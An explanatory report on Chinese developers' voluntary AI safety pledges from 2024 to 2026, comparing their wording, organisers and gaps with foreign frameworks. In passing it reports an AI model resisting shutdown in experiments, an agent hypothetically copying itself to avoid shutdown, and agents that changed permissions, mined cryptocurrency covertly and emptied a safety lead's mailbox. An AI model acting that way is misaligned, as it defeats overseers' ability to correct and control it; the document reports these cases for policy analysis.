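# Voluntary AI safety commitments by Chinese developers: content, revisions and comparison with frameworks abroad

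## What are China's voluntary AI safety commitments, and who organises them?

China's voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by Chinese technology companies about how they will build, test and release AI. The central text is the AI Safety Commitments of December 2024, a six-point pledge whose first seventeen signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Zhipu. A seven-point revision, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework (the 2025 Commitments Framework), came out in July 2025. Two pledges on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help, followed in 2026.

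No law requires companies to sign any of these four texts, but the companies did not organise them on their own. A think tank under China's industry ministry played a leading role in organising three of them. An internet association whose leaders include a former ministry official released the other in July 2026.

### Pledges, frameworks and thresholds

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company has no legal duty to make. For example, a developer might promise to red-team each model before release, which means having specialists try to make it misbehave. A developer that breaks this promise risks its reputation but not a fine. China also requires developers to register public chatbots and image generators with the government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* review of 2024 counted 302 registered systems by the end of that year.

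Voluntary promises in China usually take the form of a self-discipline pledge (自律公约), a code of conduct that companies sign together, often at the invitation of an industry body. One example is the July 2026 pact on how AI agents handle personal data. According to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026), its first signatories were Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcengine (ByteDance's cloud business) and 27 other companies. The 2024 text is titled "commitments" instead of "pledge", but it works the same way.

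A frontier safety framework is a document that a single developer publishes about its own most capable models. It lists the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, the results that would make it act, and what it would then do. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The point at which the developer must act is called a risk threshold, or red line. For instance, a company could decide to withhold any model able to guide an untrained person through making a chemical weapon. A company can sign a pledge to manage risks without publishing such a framework or setting any thresholds.

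Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 from January 2025. Once other people hold copies, the developer cannot withdraw the model or control its use, so a promise to monitor a model after release means less for an open-weight model than for one that runs only on the developer's own servers. This matters a good deal in China, where many leading developers release their weights. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the World AI Conference of July 2026, noted that Xi Jinping had reaffirmed the country's commitment to open-source AI in his speech there, even as more powerful models make open release riskier.

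### One Chinese word for safety and security

In Chinese writing about AI, the word *anquan* (安全) can mean safety, security or both, and it can extend to national security. In English-language discussion of AI, "safety" usually concerns the harm a system might do through accident, misuse or loss of human control, and "security" concerns people who might break into the system, steal it or tamper with it.

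The Communist Party has long called for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of state-linked institutes, cites the China researcher Matt Sheehan, who reads the phrase as historically referring mostly to national security and sovereign control over the technology. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology among the possible meanings of "controllable". She regards Xi's July 2026 speech as containing his first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI.

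The ambiguity affects English translations of the titles. English writers generally call the 2024 text the AI *Safety* Commitments, while the official English title of the revision uses "Security and Safety". Both Chinese titles use the same phrase, 人工智能安全承诺, so someone comparing only the English titles would see a shift towards security that is not in the Chinese titles.

The English version of the 2025 text translates *anquan* as "security", "safety" or both, depending on the context. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025), a report for the technology site IT Home, reproduces the Chinese and English versions together. Companies' *anquan* teams appear in English as "security and safety teams", the *anquan* of infrastructure as "infrastructure security", and tests of a model's *anquan* and reliability as "safety and reliability evaluations".

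A signatory that reports having tested a model for *anquan* may have tested for very different things, so readers need the list of tests to know which kind of risk it looked at. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes Fangsheng, a testing platform run by the ministry's think tank. Its *anquan* tests cover gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". It apparently also checks whether models make "appeals for rights" or show "anti-human inclinations", which might reflect concern about losing control of AI models.

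### The ministry, its think tank and the alliance

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a body of companies and research institutions, issued the 2024 pledge. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), provides the alliance's secretariat. CAICT advises on technology policy and has tested AI systems for outside parties since 2018.

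Sources differ on how independent the alliance is. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) calls it a prominent industry consortium guided by MIIT. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* says CAICT manages it, and *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes it as part of CAICT. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general, which supports the descriptions that tie it more closely to CAICT. In practice, a pledge "by AIIA" is one that CAICT staff prepared and now look after.

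The two agent pledges of 2026 came through other associations. The China Internet Association released the July pact on personal data. It too has ties to the ministry, since one of its vice-chairs, Zhao Zhiguo, is MIIT's former chief engineer (王 and 张, 2026). The November pledge was drawn up under the China Federation of Internet Societies, with CAICT again among the drafters.

### CnAISDA, the network behind the 2025 revision

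The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) began in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its founders presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up to study and reduce the risks of advanced AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
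- the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which are both under MIIT

None of the eight is a commercial developer. The English word "association" suggests a more formal body than the Chinese name does, which ends in *wangluo* ("network"). The Chinese name also lists "development" before *anquan* ("safety" or "security").

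Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents and concluded that the network's main job was to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to have the structure for testing models itself, although CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI all run their own tests. Tsinghua was the centre of the network, which used the university's postal address and telephone number. The network's leaders claimed to have government support. The researchers found this claim credible, but the exact relationship was unclear.

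In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues reported that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, had publicly confirmed the government's backing. They also reported that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website.

The network was still active on 18 July 2026, when it held a closed workshop on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) still describes CnAISDA as a "collaborative network" and names the same eight founders. Three of the workshop's four co-hosts were Tsinghua institutes. This is consistent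 with CnAISDA still borrowing its members' people and premises, though it may since have acquired some money or staff of its own.

The 2025 revision of the pledges was issued in the name of CnAISDA's members. The preamble states that CAICT leads the initiative, and Yu Xiaohui headed the group that presented it in Shanghai, so the same think tank remained in charge. The intended audience partly changed. The Chinese preamble describes self-discipline as key to winning the trust of society (社会信任), which the official English version renders as "the trust of the international community".

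### How this differs from a pledge that companies organise alone

CAICT, a ministry's think tank, leads the drafting of China's commitments and follows up with the companies afterwards. It has said that it will work with signatories of the 2025 text on disclosure and testing. Companies that organise a pledge themselves choose its wording, decide who may join and answer mainly to one another, whereas the institution that asks Chinese developers to sign belongs to a ministry that also makes policy for their business. Singer argues that this backing gives the promises particular weight, because Chinese industry initiatives typically align closely with government priorities.

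The link to the state is clearest in the voluntary pledge of 4 November 2026, which twenty organisations drafted, including Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei, Xiaomi and Baidu. In May of that year, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT had issued a joint policy on AI agents, which the Cyberspace Administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) introduced to the press. One of the tasks in that policy was to strengthen industry self-discipline. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026), which draws on CAICT's own announcement, says the pledge carries out that task.

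Governments are also involved in foreign pledges. Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments) at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Companies that sign them promise to publish risk thresholds and their responses to them. But the sixteen original signatories came from many countries, and neither host was the home regulator for most of them. MIIT has a much closer relationship with the companies that sign the Chinese commitments.

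This closeness to the ministry probably makes the promises harder to ignore. It also makes a signature weaker evidence of what a company believes, since refusing to sign may have consequences unrelated to safety. State backing does not imply strictness, either. MIIT exists to develop Chinese industry, and the 2025 preamble describes a high level of *anquan* as supporting "high-quality development". Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID, which has little connection to AI, may be in CnAISDA to represent development interests.

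### Dates and developers

| Date | Event | Organisers | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul Commitments | British and South Korean governments | 16 companies at first, one of them Chinese (Zhipu) |
| 24 December 2024 | AI Safety Commitments, six points | AIIA, with CAICT | 17 Chinese companies at first |
| February 2025 | Launch of CnAISDA in Paris | Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks | 8 founding institutions |
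| 26 July 2025 | 2025 Commitments Framework, seven points | CnAISDA members, with CAICT in the lead | Issued in the name of CnAISDA's members |
| July 2026 | Pledge on personal data in AI agents | China Internet Association | 31 companies at first |
| 4 November 2026 | Pledge on the development of AI agents, eight measures | China Federation of Internet Societies, with CAICT | 20 founding organisations |

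Zhipu, known for its GLM models, is on both the Seoul list and the Chinese list of 2024. Two more start-ups from the Chinese list, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul Commitments in February 2025, according to a British government update reported by MLex (2025).

Among the larger companies, Alibaba makes the Qwen models, Tencent makes Hunyuan, Baidu makes Ernie and Huawei makes Pangu. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has the widest reach, with over 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026 according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). DeepSeek became famous abroad with R1. Moonshot AI drew similar attention in July 2026 with Kimi K3, announced at the same time as the World AI Conference. The announcement "sparked a firestorm among U.S. policymakers", according to Samm Sacks of the think tank New America.

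## What did the seventeen companies promise in December 2024?

The AI Safety Commitments consist of a preamble and six short paragraphs. They are available in English as the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which uses another English name for AIIA. Most of the sentences open with a plain verb such as "establish", "conduct" or "encrypt", without softeners such as "should" or "where possible". The text leaves companies discretion through a few adjectives, such as "realistic" and "appropriate", and through undefined terms, such as "risk baselines".

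Some of these words are looser or tighter in Chinese than in English. The Chinese phrases below come from the 2025 revision, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which has the two languages side by side. The English of its first five commitments is almost the same as in 2024, so its Chinese is a good guide to the earlier wording. The drafters rewrote commitment VI, so the 2025 Chinese is not a guide to the earlier version of that commitment.

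| Commitment | What signatories promise | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| I. Safety teams and risk management | Name a leader and form a specialist team; set risk baselines; manage risk from development to deployment; take safety measures when releasing models openly | The team's powers, the written baselines, and a case in which a baseline changed a decision |
| II. Model testing | Red-team models before release or update; test large models for safety and reliability | A dated report for each version, with methods, results and fixes |
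| III. Data security | Detect and deal with poisoned training data; encrypt business and user data and restrict access to it | An independent security audit and a record of incidents |
| IV. Infrastructure security | Monitor software and hardware; attack their own systems to find weaknesses; prepare for incidents | Dates and scope of the tests, and accounts of what went wrong and what changed |
| V. Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's capabilities, uses, limits and risks | The published documents, compared with independent tests of the model |
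| VI. Frontier research | Assess risks in new applications such as agents and robots; share the findings | Published research, with enough detail for others to repeat it |

### Safety teams and risk baselines

The promise to appoint a leader and a specialist team is clear-cut, since a company either has such people or does not. But the commitment sets no minimum for the team's size or budget and does not give it power to delay a release, so a company could keep the promise with a team that its product managers are free to ignore. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, describes a similar problem in large companies. AI safety there usually belongs to a single small business unit, which has trouble getting the IT, research and legal departments to act, although they are also involved in managing AI systems.

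Signatories also promise to define "realistic" risk baselines. The Chinese phrase is 符合实际需求, literally "that meet actual needs". "Realistic" suggests a standard the company can reach, while the Chinese suggests one that suits the company's circumstances. In both versions, the company sets the baseline and judges whether it is good enough.

It is also unclear what "baseline" means. In computer security, the word usually means a minimum standard that every system must meet, such as a rule about passwords. A red line is different because crossing it obliges the developer to act. CAICT's report gives examples of both approaches. For basic limits, it cites Alibaba's compliance requirements on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For frontier risks, it cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which, according to CAICT, OpenAI releases only models that it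 rates at medium risk or below. Either would probably count as a baseline under commitment I, but only OpenAI's approach is designed to block a model's release because of its capabilities.

The clause on open source is even shorter. Companies promise to take "appropriate" safety measures, or 相应的 ("corresponding") measures in Chinese, without specifying what they should correspond to. In the Chinese text, the duty applies 开源时 ("when open-sourcing"), which is the last moment at which a developer that publishes its weights has any control. Singer notes that Chinese models such as DeepSeek's are especially competitive in open source, so the clause affects several signatories' main products.

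A developer might respond by removing dangerous material from the training data, testing how easily others could strip out the model's refusals, or adding a licence that forbids harmful use. These measures differ greatly in cost and effect, but any of them could count as "appropriate". CAICT acknowledges in its report that simple back-end protections, which a company runs on its own servers, are hard to apply to open models. To judge whether a company had kept this promise, an outsider would need to know which measures it took for a particular release and why it thought they were sufficient.

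### Testing before release or update

Commitment II contains the most definite duty in the pledge because it specifies when companies must act. In the Chinese version, companies promise to run red-team tests (红队测试) on AI models before releasing or updating them. The English version refers to "red-teaming experts" who "rigorously test" the models. The Chinese has no word for "rigorously", but it makes clearer that the tests themselves must be red-team tests.

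Neither version has an exception for small updates. Taken literally, this is demanding, since companies may change a popular chatbot many times a year. But the commitment does not specify how long the tests should last, whether the testers should come from outside the company, or what should happen after a bad result. If red-teamers found that a model would give usable instructions for making a nerve agent, the company could still release it without breaking commitment II, because it had tested the model. To decide what to do, it would have to rely on its own procedures for handling risk, which it promised to write under commitment I.

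For large models, signatories also agree to prioritize testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Chinese companies hope to sell AI in these fields, where mistakes such as an invented drug dose or court ruling can do real damage. CAICT's report describes two kinds of test for such errors. One compares a model's answers with reliable sources, and the other looks for contradictions with what the user wrote. In CAICT's own tests, language models produced such errors in more than 10% of outputs, and models that also handle images or sound did so in more than 30%.

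Tests of this kind show whether a model is dependable in ordinary work, but they reveal little about whether it could help someone attack a power grid. Red-teaming could reveal that, but only if the testers check for it, and the commitment lets each company choose which attacks to test.

Outsiders also have difficulty judging whether companies test at all. DeepSeek has evaluated its models internally for frontier risks, according to an unnamed source in the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* (2025), but Chinese companies, unlike American ones, do not announce the details of such work. Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release, which may show that the model is unsafe but cannot show what the developer did beforehand.

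### Data and infrastructure

The third and fourth commitments are about conventional computer security. Singer considers the pledge's requirements here more comprehensive than those in the Seoul Commitments.

Data poisoning means slipping harmful or misleading material into a training set to make the finished model misbehave. Signatories promise to detect and deal with it promptly, "ensuring" that their training data are accurate and reliable. The Chinese verb, 把控, is closer to "keep control of", a more modest and believable promise given how much text goes into a large model.

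Companies also promise to encrypt business data (业务数据, "operational data" in the English version), including trade secrets, private information and files that users upload. The English version has a separate sentence about preventing "unauthorized outputs by AI models", which could be read as a general promise to control what models say. In the Chinese version, the phrase is part of the sentence on confidential data and means that models must not unlawfully reveal such data. A chatbot would therefore breach the promise by repeating one customer's contract to another, but not by writing malware.

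Outsiders can sometimes learn about training data without the company's help. According to CAICT's report, researchers at Tsinghua University examined the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models (the fragments of text that the models read and write) and judged 46.6% of the Chinese part to be polluted. A similar study of a signatory's model might expose bad data, but it would not show whether the company had noticed the problem or tried to fix it, which is what the commitment is about.

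On infrastructure, the companies promise "regular and dynamic" penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. "Regular" could mean weekly or every two years. The companies will also "report" weaknesses, but neither language version names a recipient, so an internal memo would be enough. The incident plans must cover emergency procedures, responsibilities and subsequent improvements, but only for infrastructure incidents, such as a break-in at a data centre. A company could meet the commitment without a plan for a model that starts giving dangerous advice while the servers run normally. The pledge also does not mention protecting model weights from theft, although this matters for any company that keeps its best models closed.

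Much of the infrastructure used to run open-weight models belongs to other people. One example is Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computers. According to CAICT's report, when organisations used it to run DeepSeek's models privately, it opened a network port by default and required no login. Attackers could reach the system from outside, steal information or shut the service down. Securing DeepSeek's own servers would not protect these users.

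### Transparency about models

Under commitment V, companies promise to disclose their safety measures and explain what each model can do, where it is suitable and where it falls short. The Chinese version is firmer here because it commits companies to "publicly disclose" (公开披露) these facts, while the English version uses "provide clear information". However, the word translated as "capabilities" is 功能, which usually means "functions", the things a product is meant to do, such as translating or writing code. A company could therefore describe every function of its model without mentioning unintended capabilities, such as helping a novice to make a toxin.

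Companies may tell the public about risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means. A line in the terms of service warning that answers may be wrong would arguably satisfy this. The commitment also covers safety measures but does not mention test results. A developer could announce that it red-teams all its models without publishing the results, which would leave outsiders unable to judge the promise in commitment II.

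Even so, this is probably the easiest commitment for outsiders to check. It requires public disclosure, so anyone can see when a company publishes a model without any account of its limits. Checking whether an account is complete takes much more effort.

### Research on agents and robots

Commitment VI comes closest to addressing some researchers' concern that AI could escape human control. Companies promise to assess security risks in new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and in embodied AI (AI that operates robots and other machines). Concordia AI reports that the organisers, AIIA and CAICT, held workshops on agent safety in late 2024, where they discussed cyberattacks by agents, and that they planned norms for assessing agents.

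"Uncontrollable" can describe very different problems. An agent might delete files its user wanted to keep, or a warehouse robot might stray outside its marked area. In the most extreme case, a model might resist being switched off. CAICT's report, published a year after the pledge, uses this last kind of case to discuss uncontrollable behaviour. It cites experiments by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials. A signatory that ran similar experiments on its own agents and published the results would clearly be doing what commitment VI describes.

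A company that published a paper on bias in a hiring agent would also meet this commitment, because bias and discrimination are on the same list of examples. The paragraph also includes a promise to develop AI that helps with society's "most pressing challenges", which has more to do with useful products than with risk. The commitment only requires companies to study and share, so a company that discovered a serious problem in its agents would not have to fix it or stop selling them.

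### Who signed and who did not

The English list of signatories gives registered company names, some of them translated word for word, which makes a few well-known developers hard to spot. "DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Zero One Everything" is 01.AI and "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax. Under their familiar names, the first seventeen were:

- **Large technology companies:** Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance (through its cloud unit, Volcano Engine, also known as Volcengine)
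- **Language-model start-ups:** DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
- **Older AI companies:** iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm
- **Security and telecoms companies:** 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary

ByteDance signed through a subsidiary, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, and the pledge does not make clear whether its duties extend to the rest of ByteDance, including the team behind Doubao. China Telecom also signed through a subsidiary, while China Mobile signed as a group.

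Megvii is best known for face recognition and 360 for antivirus software, yet they made the same promises as DeepSeek. This mix of companies may partly explain why the commitments are so general. A limit on how much a model may help with biological weapons would mean little to a face recognition company.

Concordia AI points out that most of the major Chinese developers signed. However, the first list does not include the prominent start-ups Moonshot AI, StepFun, Baichuan and ModelBest. Moonshot's absence is the most striking because, a month after the signing, Singer named it alongside DeepSeek as a company whose reasoning models could compete with OpenAI's o1.

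Some of the companies that did not sign in December 2024 had already voiced concern about AI safety. In June 2024 the chief executives of Baichuan, Moonshot, Zhipu and ModelBest all spoke about it at a conference in Beijing. According to Concordia AI, Baichuan's chief executive compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and Moonshot's raised the possibility of a model with intentions of its own. Of the four companies, only Zhipu was among the first signatories six months later, and it is unclear why the others were absent. According to CAICT's report, the list had grown to 22 signatories by January 2026.

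### What the text leaves out

The commitments do not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or the use of AI in cyberattacks. The organisers knew about these dangers. CAICT had published a report on the safety of large models in September 2024 and three more on AI in December, and Concordia AI found that they dealt with weapons misuse and loss of control. The drafters probably decided to leave such risks out of the pledge, or at least did not think companies needed to promise anything specific about them.

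The commitments set no numerical thresholds either. A company need not, for instance, promise to add safeguards once a model passes a certain score on a test of hacking skill. Singer plausibly suggests that red lines might have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage.

The seventeen companies did not promise to hold back a model that they cannot make safe. The Seoul signatories agreed in May 2024 not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The closest commitment in the Chinese pledge is to have "processes and measures" for reducing risk. A company can keep that commitment and still release a model whose risks it failed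 to reduce.

The pledge also has no deadlines, so a company without a safety team can say it is still working on forming one. CAICT, the organiser, later partly addressed this by asking signatories to send details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, according to Concordia AI. Missing that date would not have broken any of the six commitments.

Finally, the pledge includes no outside audit. It gives no one the right to read a test report, inspect a data centre or question a safety team, although the companies accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" in the preamble. The Chinese preamble of 2025 uses an even broader phrase, 社会各界监督, "supervision by all sectors of society".

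## How have the commitments been revised and added to since?

CAICT and its partners presented a revised version at the World AI Conference in July 2025. They kept the first five commitments almost word for word, rewrote the sixth and added a seventh. The rewritten sixth commitment covers deliberate misuse of AI but no longer mentions agents or "uncontrollable elements". Two separate pledges made in 2026, with different groups of signatories, mention agents again.

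### The wording, clause by clause

CAICT announced the revision in an article that the security news site 安全内参 (2025) republished with the full text. In it, CAICT mentions two additions to the 2024 pledge, on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks, but does not mention that the drafters also removed part of commitment VI.

| Part | 2024 version | 2025 version | Change in substance |
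|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | "We" launch the commitments | CnAISDA's members launch them, with CAICT in the lead | Names the organisers |
| I. Teams and risk management | "Safety teams", "safety risk baselines" | "Security and safety teams", "security and safety risk baselines" | None |
| II. Model testing | "Safety and security testing" | "Security and safety testing" | None |
| III. Data security | Protects a "database" that users upload | Protects a "knowledge base" that users upload | None |
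| IV. Infrastructure security | Tests simulate "potential risks" | Tests simulate "potential risk scenarios" | None |
| V. Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's capabilities, limits and risks | Same | None |
| VI. Frontier research | Assess bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in applications such as agents and robots; share findings | Assess misuse in frontier fields; prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios | A different risk, and a duty to prevent it |
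| VII. International cooperation | No such commitment | Join global discussions, share experience, improve AI literacy | New |

The small differences in the first four commitments probably come from how translators put *anquan* into English. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) also treats the first five commitments as unchanged.

A company that met these five commitments in 2024 could therefore meet them in 2025 without doing anything more. CAICT had begun collecting examples of companies' practices in March 2025, so by July it should have had some idea of how companies interpreted "realistic" baselines and "appropriate" measures for open-source releases. It could have used the examples to define these terms, but it left them unchanged.

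### From loss of control to misuse

In the new commitment VI, companies promise to improve their assessment of how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent, or guard against (防范), potential misuse in "high-risk scenarios". The official English version translates the word for misuse (滥用) as "abuse".

The second promise goes further than the old commitment VI, which only required companies to study risks and share what they found. Suppose a developer discovers that its model can help an attacker shut down a water treatment plant. Under the 2024 version of this commitment, the developer could publish a paper about the problem and leave the model unchanged. The 2025 version would require it to act, for example by training the model to refuse these requests or checking who is using it. The developer would still decide how much was enough, and it would not have to withdraw the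 model if its measures failed.

Concordia AI pointed out that the drafters did not define "frontier fields" or "high-risk scenarios". At the session where they presented the text, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned about the misuse of advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He and the other drafters probably had such cases in mind. But a company could choose financial fraud, for example, as its high-risk scenario and do nothing about weapons.

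The revision also has drawbacks. The new commitment VI would not apply if an agent copied itself to another server to avoid a shutdown, because nobody would have misused it. The 2024 version covered such cases as an "uncontrollable element". Companies would still have to manage the risk under commitment I, which is about risk in general, but they no longer promise to look for it. The revision also removed the references to bias and discrimination.

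The organisers must have known about concerns over loss of control when they dropped it. Concordia AI reports that Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned the same conference that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped to present the revised commitments, also released a risk framework with red lines and early warning indicators for dangers such as self-replication and deception by AI systems. In the week before the conference, scientists including Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton met in Shanghai and signed a statement warning that future systems might deceive people and escape their control.

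CAICT gave no reason for the deletion in its announcement. It may have wanted to deal with agents separately, since it and AIIA were already planning in late 2024 to develop norms for assessing them. The drafters may also have preferred wording that would not become outdated as products changed.

The 2025 wording also makes it less clear what companies have to publish. In 2024, the promise to share research findings came straight after the promise to assess risks, so it clearly covered research on risks. In 2025, it is part of a sentence about developing AI "for good", and the promises on misuse come afterwards, so a company could reasonably conclude that it may keep its misuse assessments private. Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed account of how a model helps someone make a pathogen would be dangerous to publish. But a company could publish its conclusions without those details,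 and the new wording does not clearly require even that.

Concordia AI concluded that the revision puts slightly more focus on frontier safety. This seems right for misuse, since companies promise to prevent it as well as study it, but the 2025 text is weaker than the original on loss of control. The drafters changed which risk the pledge names more than they strengthened the pledge, because it still sets no threshold at which companies must act on either risk.

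### International cooperation and AI literacy

Under commitment VII, companies promise to take part in global discussions of AI safety and to share their experience of identifying, assessing and controlling risks. They also promise to educate the public, provide skills training and help close the "intelligence divide" (智能鸿沟), the gap between those who benefit from AI and those who do not.

Sharing experience could be valuable. If Alibaba found a reliable way to stop people from removing the safeguards from an open-weight model, other developers that release weights could use it too. But the commitment does not specify what companies should share or with whom, so a company could probably meet it by sending an employee to speak at a conference.

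The promises about education and training match what the Chinese government was promoting at the same conference, though they have little to do with making models safer. Premier Li Qiang reaffirmed China's support for building AI capacity in poorer countries and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, whose goals would include bridging the AI divide. The conference's action plan on global AI governance also called for international exchanges on best practices in AI safety. By adding commitment VII, the drafters in effect asked companies to support this diplomacy.

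CAICT seems to have valued the pledge partly for how it would look abroad. It reported in its announcement that foreign participants at the conference had highly praised China's work on voluntary commitments.

### Who signed which version

The list of signatories grew from 17 to 22 companies by July 2025. Concordia AI found the five new names on a website that CAICT and AIIA had just launched:

- Honor and Vivo, which make phones
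- ZTE, which makes telecoms equipment
- Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, which sell cybersecurity products

None of them is among China's best-known language model developers. Moonshot AI, StepFun, Baichuan and ModelBest were missing from the first list and were still missing.

In its January 2026 report, CAICT counts the 22 companies as signatories of the 2024 commitments and describes the website as the disclosure site for that pledge. CAICT says in the same passage that it led the release of the seven-point 2025 text, but gives no number of signatories for it. Concordia AI, by contrast, reported the new names as part of the revision, which might suggest that all 22 companies had signed the 2025 text.

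The 2025 preamble adds to the confusion about who is making the commitments. Its "we" refers to CnAISDA's member institutions, whereas in 2024 "we" presumably meant the companies listed at the end of the pledge. Taken literally, this means that Tsinghua University, as a member, has promised to red-team its models before release and encrypt its business data. Some members do build models, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, which announced a reasoning model called SafeWork-R1 at the conference, but the commitments were clearly written for companies.

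CAICT's announcement refers to unnamed "signatory companies" (签署企业) that will help CAICT put the 2025 text into practice. These are most likely the companies that signed the 2024 version. CAICT may think their signatures carry over, but it is hard to hold a company to a new promise without evidence that the company agreed to it.

The safest reading is that the 22 companies have accepted the six commitments of 2024 and that CnAISDA's members have endorsed the seven of 2025. If this is right, the companies are still committed to studying "uncontrollable elements" in agents, even though the 2025 text no longer mentions these elements, but they may not yet have promised to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios.

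### Did DeepSeek drop out?

Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was absent from the second round of commitments. It would be a bad sign for the whole scheme if China's most famous AI start-up had declined to renew its promises. A reader replied that the "second round" was only a plan for future work, which companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek was among the companies that disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the original commitments.

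CAICT's figures support the first part of this reply, as they show no sign of a second round of signing that DeepSeek could have missed. The 22 signatures belong to the 2024 pledge, which DeepSeek signed at the start. However, the 2025 text is poorly described as a "work plan", because it consists of commitments in the same form as the earlier ones.

It is still unclear whether DeepSeek took part in the disclosures. CAICT reported that 18 companies described their practices in July 2025, but did not name them. Four of the 22 signatories apparently did not take part. If DeepSeek was one of them, that would suggest it was taking the pledge less seriously, but it would not amount to withdrawing.

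### The first agent pledge and the state's own initiative

By 2026, AI agents were causing problems. 香港01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) describes agents that changed system permissions late at night, used servers to mine cryptocurrency without their engineers' knowledge, and emptied the personal mailbox of someone in charge of safety.

Testing a model before release, as companies promise in commitment II, offers limited protection against such incidents, because an agent's behaviour depends partly on the tools and accounts people give it later. Yang Xiaofang, a security specialist at Alibaba, argued at that year's World AI Conference that companies need to analyse how their agents behave and manage them throughout a project.

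The government acted before the companies did. In May 2026, three agencies issued their joint policy on agents, partly to support "AI Plus", the State Council's programme for spreading AI through the economy (World Internet Conference, 2026).

The China Internet Association's pact on personal data followed in July. An agent that books a holiday may need someone's passport number, calendar and payment details, and may pass them on to several other services. According to TechNode, the pact is meant to standardise how agents collect, process and use such data. TechNode reports no specific terms, so it is hard to tell whether the 31 companies promised more than Chinese privacy law already requires. The association also released a pact on mini-programs, which are small apps that run inside larger ones such as WeChat, at the same time. Tencent, Ant Group and Baidu were among the signatories of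 the mini-program pact.

A few days later, on 17 July, the Cyberspace Administration and other organisations presented the Global Cooperation Initiative on Mutual Trust, Interconnection and Interoperability of Intelligent Agents at the World AI Conference. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) describes it as an international proposal from China's internet regulator, so it is not a company pledge, although one came out in the same month.

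The Greek news site Sofokleous10 (2026) summarised the initiative's requests to other countries. Most are about helping the technology spread, for example by recognising one another's technical standards and building shared infrastructure. Only a few concern harm, including requests for strong safeguards that respect basic ethical principles and better protection for data that crosses borders.

### The November convention on agents

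CAICT and the other founders released the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development (智能体发展自律公约) on 4 November 2026, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. 快科技 lists its eight measures:

1. Build systems of trust for agents.
2. Build infrastructure to connect agents.
3. Make agents from different companies work together better.
4. Protect agents better against security risks.
5. Improve the governance of agents.
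6. Protect users' rights.
7. Speed up the use of agents across industries.
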